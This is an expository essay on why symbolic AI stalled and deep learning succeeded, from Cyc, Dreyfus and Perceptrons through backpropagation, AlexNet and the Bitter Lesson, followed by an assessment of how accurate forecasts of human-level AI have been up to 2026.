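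Lenat thought people had to enter this knowledge by hand because a program needs some of it before it can learn much by reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. A program cannot work this out without already knowing something about police and demonstrators. Lenat held that statistics about which words occur together would not help. He planned to enter about a million facts and rules by hand and then have Cyc learn by reading, starting in the mid-1990s.

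Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how Cyc's staff decided what to enter. They took sentences from ordinary texts and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader to choose the right meaning. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. So Cyc needs the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff then made each fact as general as they could, so that "horses have heads" became "animals have heads". One rule, that two groups in the biological classification do not overlap unless one contains the other, replaced about a hundred million statements such as "no moose is a mouse".

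The same paper works through a question readers would not think to ask, which is whether a person is smiling when she sees her daughter take her first step. Cyc reasons roughly as follows.

1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so she loves her daughter.
2. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and someone who sees an event knows who did what.
3. Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
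4. Happy people smile, so she is probably smiling.

Reaching the conclusion takes six general rules, each true only most of the time. Lenat's team first gave every assertion a certainty factor, as in MYCIN, but the scheme became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. They switched to treating assertions as true by default and comparing the arguments for and against a conclusion.

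Speed was also a problem. A general theorem prover runs extremely slowly in a logic rich enough to express "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize." Lenat's team therefore stored assertions in several forms and wrote reasoning programs for particular kinds of question, about 20 by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One of these works out chains of location in advance, so that Cyc can find in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Lenat added in a footnote that the general theorem prover, used only as a last resort, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. His team had switched it off about ten years earlier, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

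### What the effort bought

In 1995 Lenat reported that Cyc had about a million hand-written assertions after a hundred person-years of work. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the project's totals after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

Those figures allow a test of Lenat's central idea. In a 1989 book, which Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* quotes, he argued that "the more you know, the more and faster you can learn". His staff entered about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995, and the average over the whole project was about 15,000. The comparison is loose because some assertions are much harder to write than others. But a 50% gain over nearly three decades looks like the result of better tools and more practice, not of a program learning on its own.

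Cyc worked in a limited sense. It could tell how many thumbs one of Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmothers had, and give its reasons. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, who questioned it briefly in 1994, told Stanford Magazine that its knowledge and reasoning fell short of what had been claimed. By 2016 Lenat considered it largely finished. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Lenat's company never entered it in the public tests that other researchers used, so outsiders could not easily compare it with other systems.

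Lenat wrote that he began "knowing we had little chance of success", but somebody had to try it. The result is strong evidence against the belief that a million hand-written facts, or even 30 million, would enable a program to learn the rest by reading, but it does not show that knowledge was unimportant.

### Dreyfus's case against the symbolic approach

Dreyfus, then a philosopher at MIT, pointed out in the 1965 RAND Corporation report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that in translation, games, problem solving and pattern recognition, researchers had got quick results on easy cases and then slowed down. They saw the slowdown as a delay, but Dreyfus compared them to alchemists, who had real successes with distillation and mistook them for progress towards making gold.

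In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus thought that people did things no program of the day attempted. A strong chess player first notices that one part of the board looks promising, "zeroes in" on it, and only then counts out moves. A reader likewise takes the right meaning of a word from its context without going through a list of the wrong ones. The machine translation programs that ALPAC condemned in 1966, which mistranslated "tissues" as "fabrics", could have illustrated his point.

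In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus blamed AI's difficulties on four assumptions its researchers made: that the brain works like a set of digital switches, that the mind processes information by following rules, that people can state all knowledge formally, and that the world consists of separate facts. He replied that to apply a rule, a program has to know which facts about the situation matter. If it uses a second rule to decide that, it needs a third to apply the second, and so on. People escape this regress, he argued, because they are already in the situation, with a body and with things they want. McCarthy's examiner with the barometer faces the same problem, but McCarthy expected logic to solve it eventually.

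Dreyfus was right about the 1960s and 1970s. He described the slowdown a year before ALPAC and eight years before Lighthill, and he thought the difficulty lay in skills that people use without thinking. Simon believed the opposite, and Mitchell quotes him as saying that everything of interest in cognition happens "above the 100-millisecond level", which is about how long it takes to recognize your mother. But recognizing a face turned out to be much harder to program than algebra.

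Hubert Dreyfus was wrong about what a machine needs to play chess well. He had stressed how badly programs played, and in 1967 he lost a game to MacHack. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov by brute-force search, without anything much like a master's intuitive sense of a position.

Dreyfus's larger mistake was to present the limits of hand-written rules as the limits of digital computers. Neural networks run on digital computers without hand-written rules. He viewed such networks more favorably in the 1980s, but in 1992 he still doubted that they would generalize as people do unless they shared human bodies and needs. That doubt is hard to reconcile with language models, which learn mostly from text and now translate and converse well.

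### What Minsky and Papert proved

Neural networks were available as an alternative in the 1960s. Rosenblatt's perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. A simple procedure adjusts the weights after each mistake. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out mathematically what a perceptron can compute.

The simplest function a perceptron cannot compute is whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. To compute it with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, the perceptron would have to satisfy four conditions.

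```
neither input on:   0        ≤  t
first on only:      w₁       >  t
second on only:     w₂       >  t
both on:            w₁ + w₂  ≤  t
```

Adding the second and third lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth line. No weights work, so training cannot find any.

The book's main theorems concern perceptrons that process a picture through many small detectors. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one detector is connected to every point in the picture. It can tell whether a shape is all in one piece only if its detectors cover more points as the picture gets larger. A perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small patch cannot do either.

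A second layer removes the first difficulty. One middle unit detects "at least one input is on", another detects "both are on", and the output unit answers yes when the first is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody had a good way to train the middle units, because the correct answer is known only for the output. Their "intuitive judgment" was that adding layers would prove sterile, and they called for research to confirm or reject this. Many readers mistook this judgment for part of the proof. Money and students moved away from neural networks for more than ten years.

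### What backpropagation changed

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, a way to train the middle units. They replaced the yes-or-no threshold with a smooth curve, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. They could then use calculus to work backwards from the output and find how each weight affects the error. The smallest case has one input x, one middle unit h, one output y and a correct answer t.

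```
h = s(w·x)      y = s(v·h)      error E = ½(y − t)²

effect of v on E:   (y − t) · y(1 − y) · h
effect of w on E:   (y − t) · y(1 − y) · v · h(1 − h) · x
```

If x = 1, w = 0, v = 1 and t = 1, then h is 0.5, y is 0.62 and the error is 0.071. The effect of w is −0.022, so raising w by 0.1 should lower the error by 0.0022, which it does. The two formulas start with the same factors, so the computer can reuse them as it moves back through the layers. It can therefore adjust millions of weights with only a few times the work of running the network once.

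Others had found backpropagation earlier, but Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits Hinton and his colleagues with making it popular, which brought new people into the field. One was Yann LeCun, who spent a year with Hinton in Toronto and joined Bell Laboratories in 1988. By the mid-1990s banks were using his networks to read cheques. Few other applications worked as well. Mitchell writes that the networks of the 1980s and 1990s did well on fairly simple problems but did not scale up to complex ones, and many researchers turned to statistical methods that were easier to analyse.

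Slow computers, and not only the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, probably explain the seventeen lost years that followed it. LeCun's 1989 digit reader trained for three days on a Sun workstation that ran at about 10 MIPS. On the 1-MIPS machines that most laboratories had until then, each attempt would have taken about a month. Somebody who knew backpropagation in 1970 could have shown that it worked on toy problems, but probably not much more.

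### The turn of 2012

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet in 2006, according to VentureBeat's *10 years on, AI pioneers Hinton, LeCun, Li say deep learning revolution*. Tens of thousands of people hired over the internet sorted its photographs, which came to number about 14 million, into categories. From 2010, research groups competed each year to write programs to sort photographs into a thousand of these categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and the organizers counted an error if none was right.

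In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all in Toronto, won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry, which used features designed by people. Their program, AlexNet, was a convolutional network like LeCun's, in which the same small detectors scan every part of the picture. It had eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights, while LeCun's 1989 network had fewer than 10,000 weights. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs for five to six days, using two graphics processors made for video games. A Swiss group had won smaller contests with similar methods the year before.

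By 2015 the best error rate on the same task was under 4%. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy had tested himself on a sample of the pictures and got about 5% wrong. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Recent progress in image recognition* predicts that a historian writing in 2100 will single out 2011 to 2015 as a time of huge breakthroughs in computer vision.

AlexNet supports part of each explanation. Nobody had written down what a dog looks like, and the network learned it from examples, as Dreyfus's critique of rules would lead one to expect. But it also needed a great deal of human knowledge, in the form of 1.2 million labels. The method was mostly from the 1980s, with some useful additions, and hardware made it practical. By a rough count, training AlexNet took seven million times as many multiplications as training LeCun's 1989 digit reader, and would have taken his workstation about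 60,000 years.

### The digit reader of 1989 with the methods of 2022

More data, better methods and faster machines arrived together in 2012, so the contest cannot show how much each mattered. In 2022 Karpathy tried to separate their effects on a smaller problem. He rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and trained it to recognize handwritten digits. The original images seem to be lost, so he took 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images from a later collection, MNIST, and shrank them to the old size. The table gives his results. Its mistake counts are calculated from the error rates, and in four of the runs they are one higher than the counts he printed.

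| Version of the network | Training images | Test error | Mistakes out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's result, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% | about 100 |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 4.09% | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error | 7,291 | 4.38% | 88 |
| Also a modern training algorithm | 7,291 | 3.59% | 72 |
| Also slightly shifted copies of the images | 7,291 | 2.19% | 44 |
| Also dropout and simpler units | 7,291 | 1.59% | 32 |
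| Old methods, more data | 50,000 | 2.74% | 55 |
| New methods, more data | 50,000 | 1.25% | 25 |

Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too much on any of them. Modern methods removed 61% of the copy's mistakes, and nearly seven times as much data removed 33%. Both together removed 69%, much less than the sum, partly because the shifted images work like extra data. The last gain, from 32 mistakes to 25, is small enough that it could be luck.

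Faster computers shortened each trial but did not lower the error directly, because the network stayed the same size throughout. Karpathy's laptop did the original three-day training run in 90 seconds, nearly 3,000 times faster. The best version without extra data needed 80 passes through the images, compared with LeCun's 23, and would have taken more than ten days on his workstation. The run with old methods and more data showed the network an image five million times, thirty times the original number, and would have taken about three months. A researcher in 1989 could have programmed every change in the table, but would have had to wait weeks to learn whether each one helped.

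Karpathy thought he could not have improved the 1989 system much further without a bigger computer. He also remarked that, apart from their size, the overall design of such networks had changed little in 33 years. Digits are an easy problem, and the shares would no doubt be different on a harder one. But the experiment suggests that neural-network researchers had the right general approach by 1989 and lacked some small inventions, which they could hardly have found without being able to run experiments quickly.

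### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, drew a general rule from this kind of history. He argued that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first and satisfies them. Later their progress flattens out, and somebody overtakes them with a general method, search or learning, that uses more computing power.

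He gave four cases. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. Some twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models displaced programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract, and in vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed features. The speech case is slightly oversimplified. Harpy, which did best in the 1976 tests, searched a network that its makers had compiled from a hand-written grammar and pronunciations, and statistical methods took over only in the following decade.

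Sutton also explained that researchers repeat the mistake because they plan as if computing power will stay constant. If it did, adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. According to Moravec's history, the computers AI researchers used did stay at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. If he is correct, writing rules during those years was a sensible choice by Sutton's reasoning, though the researchers were wrong to expect the rules to add up to general intelligence.

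The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that Sutton had overlooked the human work that still goes into neural networks. Convolutional networks scan the whole picture with the same detectors because their designers know that an object can appear anywhere in it. People also design each network and label its training images, and Brooks considered this just as much a way of building in knowledge. As an example of what networks still lacked, he cited one that classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45-mph speed limit sign. No driver would make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. He added that people need far fewer examples than networks do, that only very large companies could pay for such training, and that chips were improving more slowly than before.

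Since 2020, networks with much less built-in knowledge of pictures have matched convolutional ones when trained on hundreds of millions of images. But Karpathy found that a small network of this type did worse than the convolutional one when trained on only 7,291 images. Built-in knowledge therefore seems to be worth most when data and computing power are scarce, which agrees with Sutton. Both were scarce in every decade that the argument from slow progress relies on. The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* mentions a study of twenty years of papers from a leading vision conference, which found that the field followed Sutton's principles closely.

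### Do learned systems need symbolic parts?

The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that the winning programs were never purely learned. In 2018 he pointed out that people had built the rules of the game and a method of searching a tree of moves into AlphaGo's successors. In 2023 he and Lenat argued that language models lack reliable knowledge and reasoning. Their examples included a lawyers' filing with six invented cases, and a chatbot's claim that there was no way to know whether Romeo dies in the play. They proposed joining a language model to a system like Cyc, so that each could check the other. After Lenat's death, Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that what Lenat had attempted "still must be done".

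Individual mistakes are weak evidence, since newer models answer most such questions correctly. Lenat's own test is stronger evidence. He had written that statistics could not settle who "they" were in the sentence about the police. By 2019 a network trained on ordinary text, and then on thousands of similar puzzles, was solving about 90% of a standard set of such sentences. A few of the puzzles had verbal giveaways, but not enough to explain the result. Machines acquired much of their common sense by learning to read, whereas Lenat had thought they needed it first.

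By 2025 the dispute had moved to what counts as a symbolic part. Marcus argued that summer that language models that write and run Python are already hybrids, since Python is a symbolic language. That is true, but these models learned when to use Python, and nobody wrote their common sense in by hand. It is also unclear how often they need such tools, since language models have solved Olympiad problems in plain English without a proof checker.

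Sutton, too, has reservations about treating the success of language models as a victory for his argument. In a podcast interview in September 2025, he complained that they learn to imitate what people write, with no goal of their own and no way to find out from the world whether they were right. He expected programs that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter lesson. In the same month, the economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepted that computing power plus general methods keeps winning, and raised the still unsettled questions of which problems this holds for and what tools people will need for the rest.

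### How long still?

If the first explanation is right and people must write the knowledge in by hand, the argument from rate can use the speed at which they do it. Around 2001, Lenat estimated that a typical person knows about 100 million things of the kind Cyc stored, and Cyc held about 1.5 million. A team of 50, each adding 10,000 assertions a year, would have needed almost 200 years to enter the rest. Hiring more people would not have helped much, because Lenat's company found that larger teams generally got less done in total. On these assumptions, "centuries" was a reasonable answer. But the calculation no longer applies once a program can take in knowledge by reading, and the speed of manual entry can't be used to predict when that will happen.

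If symbolic AI was the wrong method, the forty years measure how long people stayed with it. They contain little information about when the right method would arrive, which could have been a year or a century later. Dreyfus gave no date, and his argument could not have supplied one. To predict the breakthrough, a forecaster in 2000 who agreed with him would have had to be among the few people who recognised that neural networks, already being used to read cheques, were a better candidate.

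Sutton's version gives a date because it ties progress to computing power. With Moravec's 1998 estimate of the human brain's computing power, that date is in the 2020s. Anyone who accepts the general rule but thinks, as Marcus does, that learned systems still lack something essential can't give a date until someone works out what is missing. McCarthy held that position in 1977. The pace of progress from 1960 to 2000 is a good guide to future progress only if the field was missing knowledge, and only while people have to type that knowledge in.

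## How accurate were the forecasts people made along the way?

Several researchers in the 1960s predicted dates for human-level AI that have since passed, though nobody then knew whether AI lacked computing power, knowledge or the right method. Muehlhauser checked the original sources of the best-known predictions, which people still cite as proof that AI forecasters are always too optimistic. He found that some were more modest than the usual quotations suggest, and that the strongest optimism lasted only from 1956 to about 1973.

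### What the founders predicted

In his 1957 talk, Simon made ten-year forecasts for chess and for music that critics would admire. He also said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no year. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". He was explaining how people and machines would divide up jobs, and he expected people to keep an economic advantage in work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face services. This context softens the forecast, and he was right that people would keep these kinds of work, but he was still badly wrong about what machines could do in 1980.

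I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, made several forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978 and the cost as about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. By 1970 his forecast was "c. 1994 ± 10", 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

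Minsky said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. He died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

The most extreme prediction people attribute to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in Life magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent time with Darrach for the article, said that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen and printed imaginary quotations. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey, suitably equipped, could explore the Moon for months without instructions. Minsky later said that in 1970 he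 had shared McCarthy's view that the wait could be from four to 400 years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981.

McCarthy's own forecast, five to 500 years, is so wide that it could not be proved too optimistic before 2477. He may have been more optimistic earlier. Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Muehlhauser found no record of the wide range before 1977, and he guesses that McCarthy began with expectations much like Simon's and Minsky's.

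### The sceptics of the time

Many people who heard these forecasts did not believe them. At a panel discussion in 1961, Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, described the limits of computers at the time. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it left out improvement. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, with the right program, could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live to see it. By the time Pierce died in 2002, software could read most print, though on far faster machines than a 704.

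Shannon, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, made forecasts closer to Pierce's than to Minsky's. He wrote in 1963 that first-rate machine translation would need some notion of meaning and might take a long time. He expected nothing spectacular from imitating networks of nerve cells in the next decade or two, and thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". These judgements have held up well. He also warned that people tend to extrapolate along a straight line while technology grows exponentially, so their predictions are too conservative more often than not.

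Most early AI papers did not forecast how fast the field would move. The quotable predictions come from the few researchers who made them, and those researchers were probably the most hopeful.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972

The best check on the founders' forecasts is a poll that Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, reported in the early 1970s. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's paper gives few details of the method, so we don't know how the 67 were chosen.

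Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years. Almost all later surveys had shorter medians, mostly 30 to 40 years. The form apparently offered only five options, so some people who expected 35 years may have ticked 50. She also counted 63 respondents in the poll, compared with eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the main collection of published forecasts. The common view that early forecasts were wildly optimistic rests on those few public statements.

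Nearly three in five of the 1972 respondents expected human-level AI by 2022. By most definitions they were too optimistic, though much less so than Simon. If human-level AI arrives in 2042, a date that many of today's researchers would accept, the median respondent will have expected 50 years for something that took 70, and Simon, in 1960, will have expected 20 years for something that took 82.

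Over the next two decades, hardly anyone published a date for human-level AI. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three individual forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on computing power. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about selling expert systems.

### A study of 95 predictions and its spreadsheet error

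Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to measure how good such forecasts are. They started from 257 published statements about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of those dates to a single year, using the middle of any range or the year for which the forecaster gave even odds.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The evidence did not support it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check named a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found more support for a second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded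 that expertise added nothing.

AI Impacts later noticed that their public spreadsheet didn't record whether a forecaster was an expert. It had a column for how the forecaster had reached the date, with eight possible entries, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", and Sotala agreed that they must have misread it. As a result, Good, Moravec, Rodney Brooks and two others were counted as both experts and non-experts. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter was counted as a non-expert, and Darrach, who wrote the Life article, was counted as an expert.

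Armstrong then sorted the same data by what the forecasters did for a living:

| Forecaster | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers aiming at general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people who had chosen to work on general AI expected it soonest. Either they knew more or they had chosen the work because they were hopeful, and the data cannot show which.

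The comparison with failed predictions has another weakness, which remains even after the spreadsheet is corrected. Until human-level AI exists, we can show that a forecast was too early once its date has passed, as with 1994, but we can't show that a forecast like 2200 is too late. All fifteen failures were therefore bound to be too early, whatever the forecasters' real bias. Measuring that bias requires forecasts of narrower achievements, some of which have since happened.

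### Forecasts that could fail in either direction

Forecasts about Go are the standard example of excessive pessimism. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go, but it took nineteen. Rémi Coulom, who had helped invent the search method behind the advances of 2006, was also too pessimistic. In 2014 he guessed that it would take perhaps ten more years, and it took two.

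Single quotations, like Simon's, prove little about how accurate forecasts were. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, is a fairer test. It asked machine-learning researchers when each of 32 narrow tasks would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) estimated that the median answers implied about nine of the tasks would be feasible by early 2023, and judged that ten were.

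Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The researchers scored 0.19, and someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The researchers would have done worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times as soon (0.27), so they had no strong bias toward expecting these tasks too early or too late. However, Levermore's judgements were partly subjective, and there were only 32 tasks.

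In other cases, forecasters have been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their probabilities with what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On average, the specialists had given the four outcomes that occurred a 25% chance and the superforecasters 10%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

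The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel on AI. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that experts were substantially underestimating progress. The forecast was too low, but by less than the percentages suggest. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

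Something similar happened in spring 2026, when the panel forecast the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours in April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, which makes these measurements, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

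One might expect enthusiasts to overshoot. At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly its own followers, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by a research group that tracks AI trends, compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Before the forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
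|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering (RE-Bench, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Computer security contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
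| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were close on most tests, nearly half too low on revenue, and too high on public concern. The revenue forecast started from a figure that was already out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.

### Where caution proved right

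Levermore found that between 2016 and 2023 AI had progressed faster than the surveyed researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in robotics and game playing. The researchers had given a 50% chance that, by about 2022, a robot would fold laundry as well and as quickly as a shop assistant, but no laboratory had shown one by then. In 1978 McCarthy said that domestic robots were between five and 500 years away, and almost fifty years later no robot on sale can do general housework.

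The researchers of 2016 therefore got the number of successes about right but the fields partly wrong. One reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is that particular abilities can appear suddenly while overall performance improves steadily. For example, language models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The report adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

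A forecaster who is right about language and mathematics can still be wrong about human-level AI if the definition includes physical work. Current surveys differ on whether to include it.

### The dates people give in 2026

The table shows the date by which each group gives even odds.

| Who answered | When | What they were dating | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
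| The same researchers | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Digest's participants (Epoch AI) | Start of 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2030 |

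The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on such an AI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20% moves the date by which the experts see a 50% chance of its arrival to between 2050 and 2065.

On Metaculus, a website where the public enters forecasts, the median date in July 2026 for the arrival of "weakly general AI" was August 2028. Such a system must pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The median for a stronger system, which must also withstand two hours of expert questioning and direct a robot to assemble a model car, was October 2032.

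Researchers' forecasts have moved earlier with each AI Impacts survey. For machines that can do every task, Portfolio gives 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. Levermore gives 2056 for the 2016 survey. The date for automating every occupation fell from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and then to 2098. Metaculus's date for the stronger system, by contrast, has moved later since the beginning of 2025, when it was about 2031.

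Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone reaches a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. According to Levermore, people asked the first question in 2016 put a 50% chance 40 years away, while those asked the second gave a 30% chance within 40 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which used to be reported separately, and showing how much individual forecasts vary.

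The newest poll that gives dates is smaller. In the first days of October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought such AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five. Yet 52% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have said this while also saying that such AI already existed or would arrive within five years, which suggests that some of them expect the breakthrough very soon.

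### How much to discount a forecast made now

Early forecasts predicted progress too soon, but the scored forecasts don't support adding a fixed delay to every forecast. Adding 50% to the researchers' timelines for the 2016 milestones would have made them less accurate, and the more recent forecasts that missed on language, coding and mathematics were mostly too late.

The case for more uncertainty is much stronger. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive meets few of the conditions under which, according to Armstrong and Sotala, experts tend to judge well. Most forecasters get no feedback, and the event is unique. They could still break the problem into parts or check a model against the available data, but Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly many did not. People can often estimate how long known work will take, but nobody can say how long it will take to find a missing insight.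 Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases and found that experts were generally overconfident.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If "variation" means variance, anyone who relies on a single expert should widen that expert's range by roughly 40%, because doubling the variance multiplies the standard deviation by the square root of two, or about 1.4.

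Forecasts also depend on who makes them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. Portfolio reports the opposite problem, that employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff. Armstrong's regrouped data showed a similar divide. Company staff see unreleased systems, but they also have careers, and often shares, that depend on success, so their predicted dates deserve less trust than their descriptions of what current systems can do.

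People's accuracy on short-term questions is not a good guide to whose long-term forecasts to trust. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. The institute's 2022 tournament found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. It also found that two simple rules, "no change" and "continue the trend", did at least as well as the individual forecasters.

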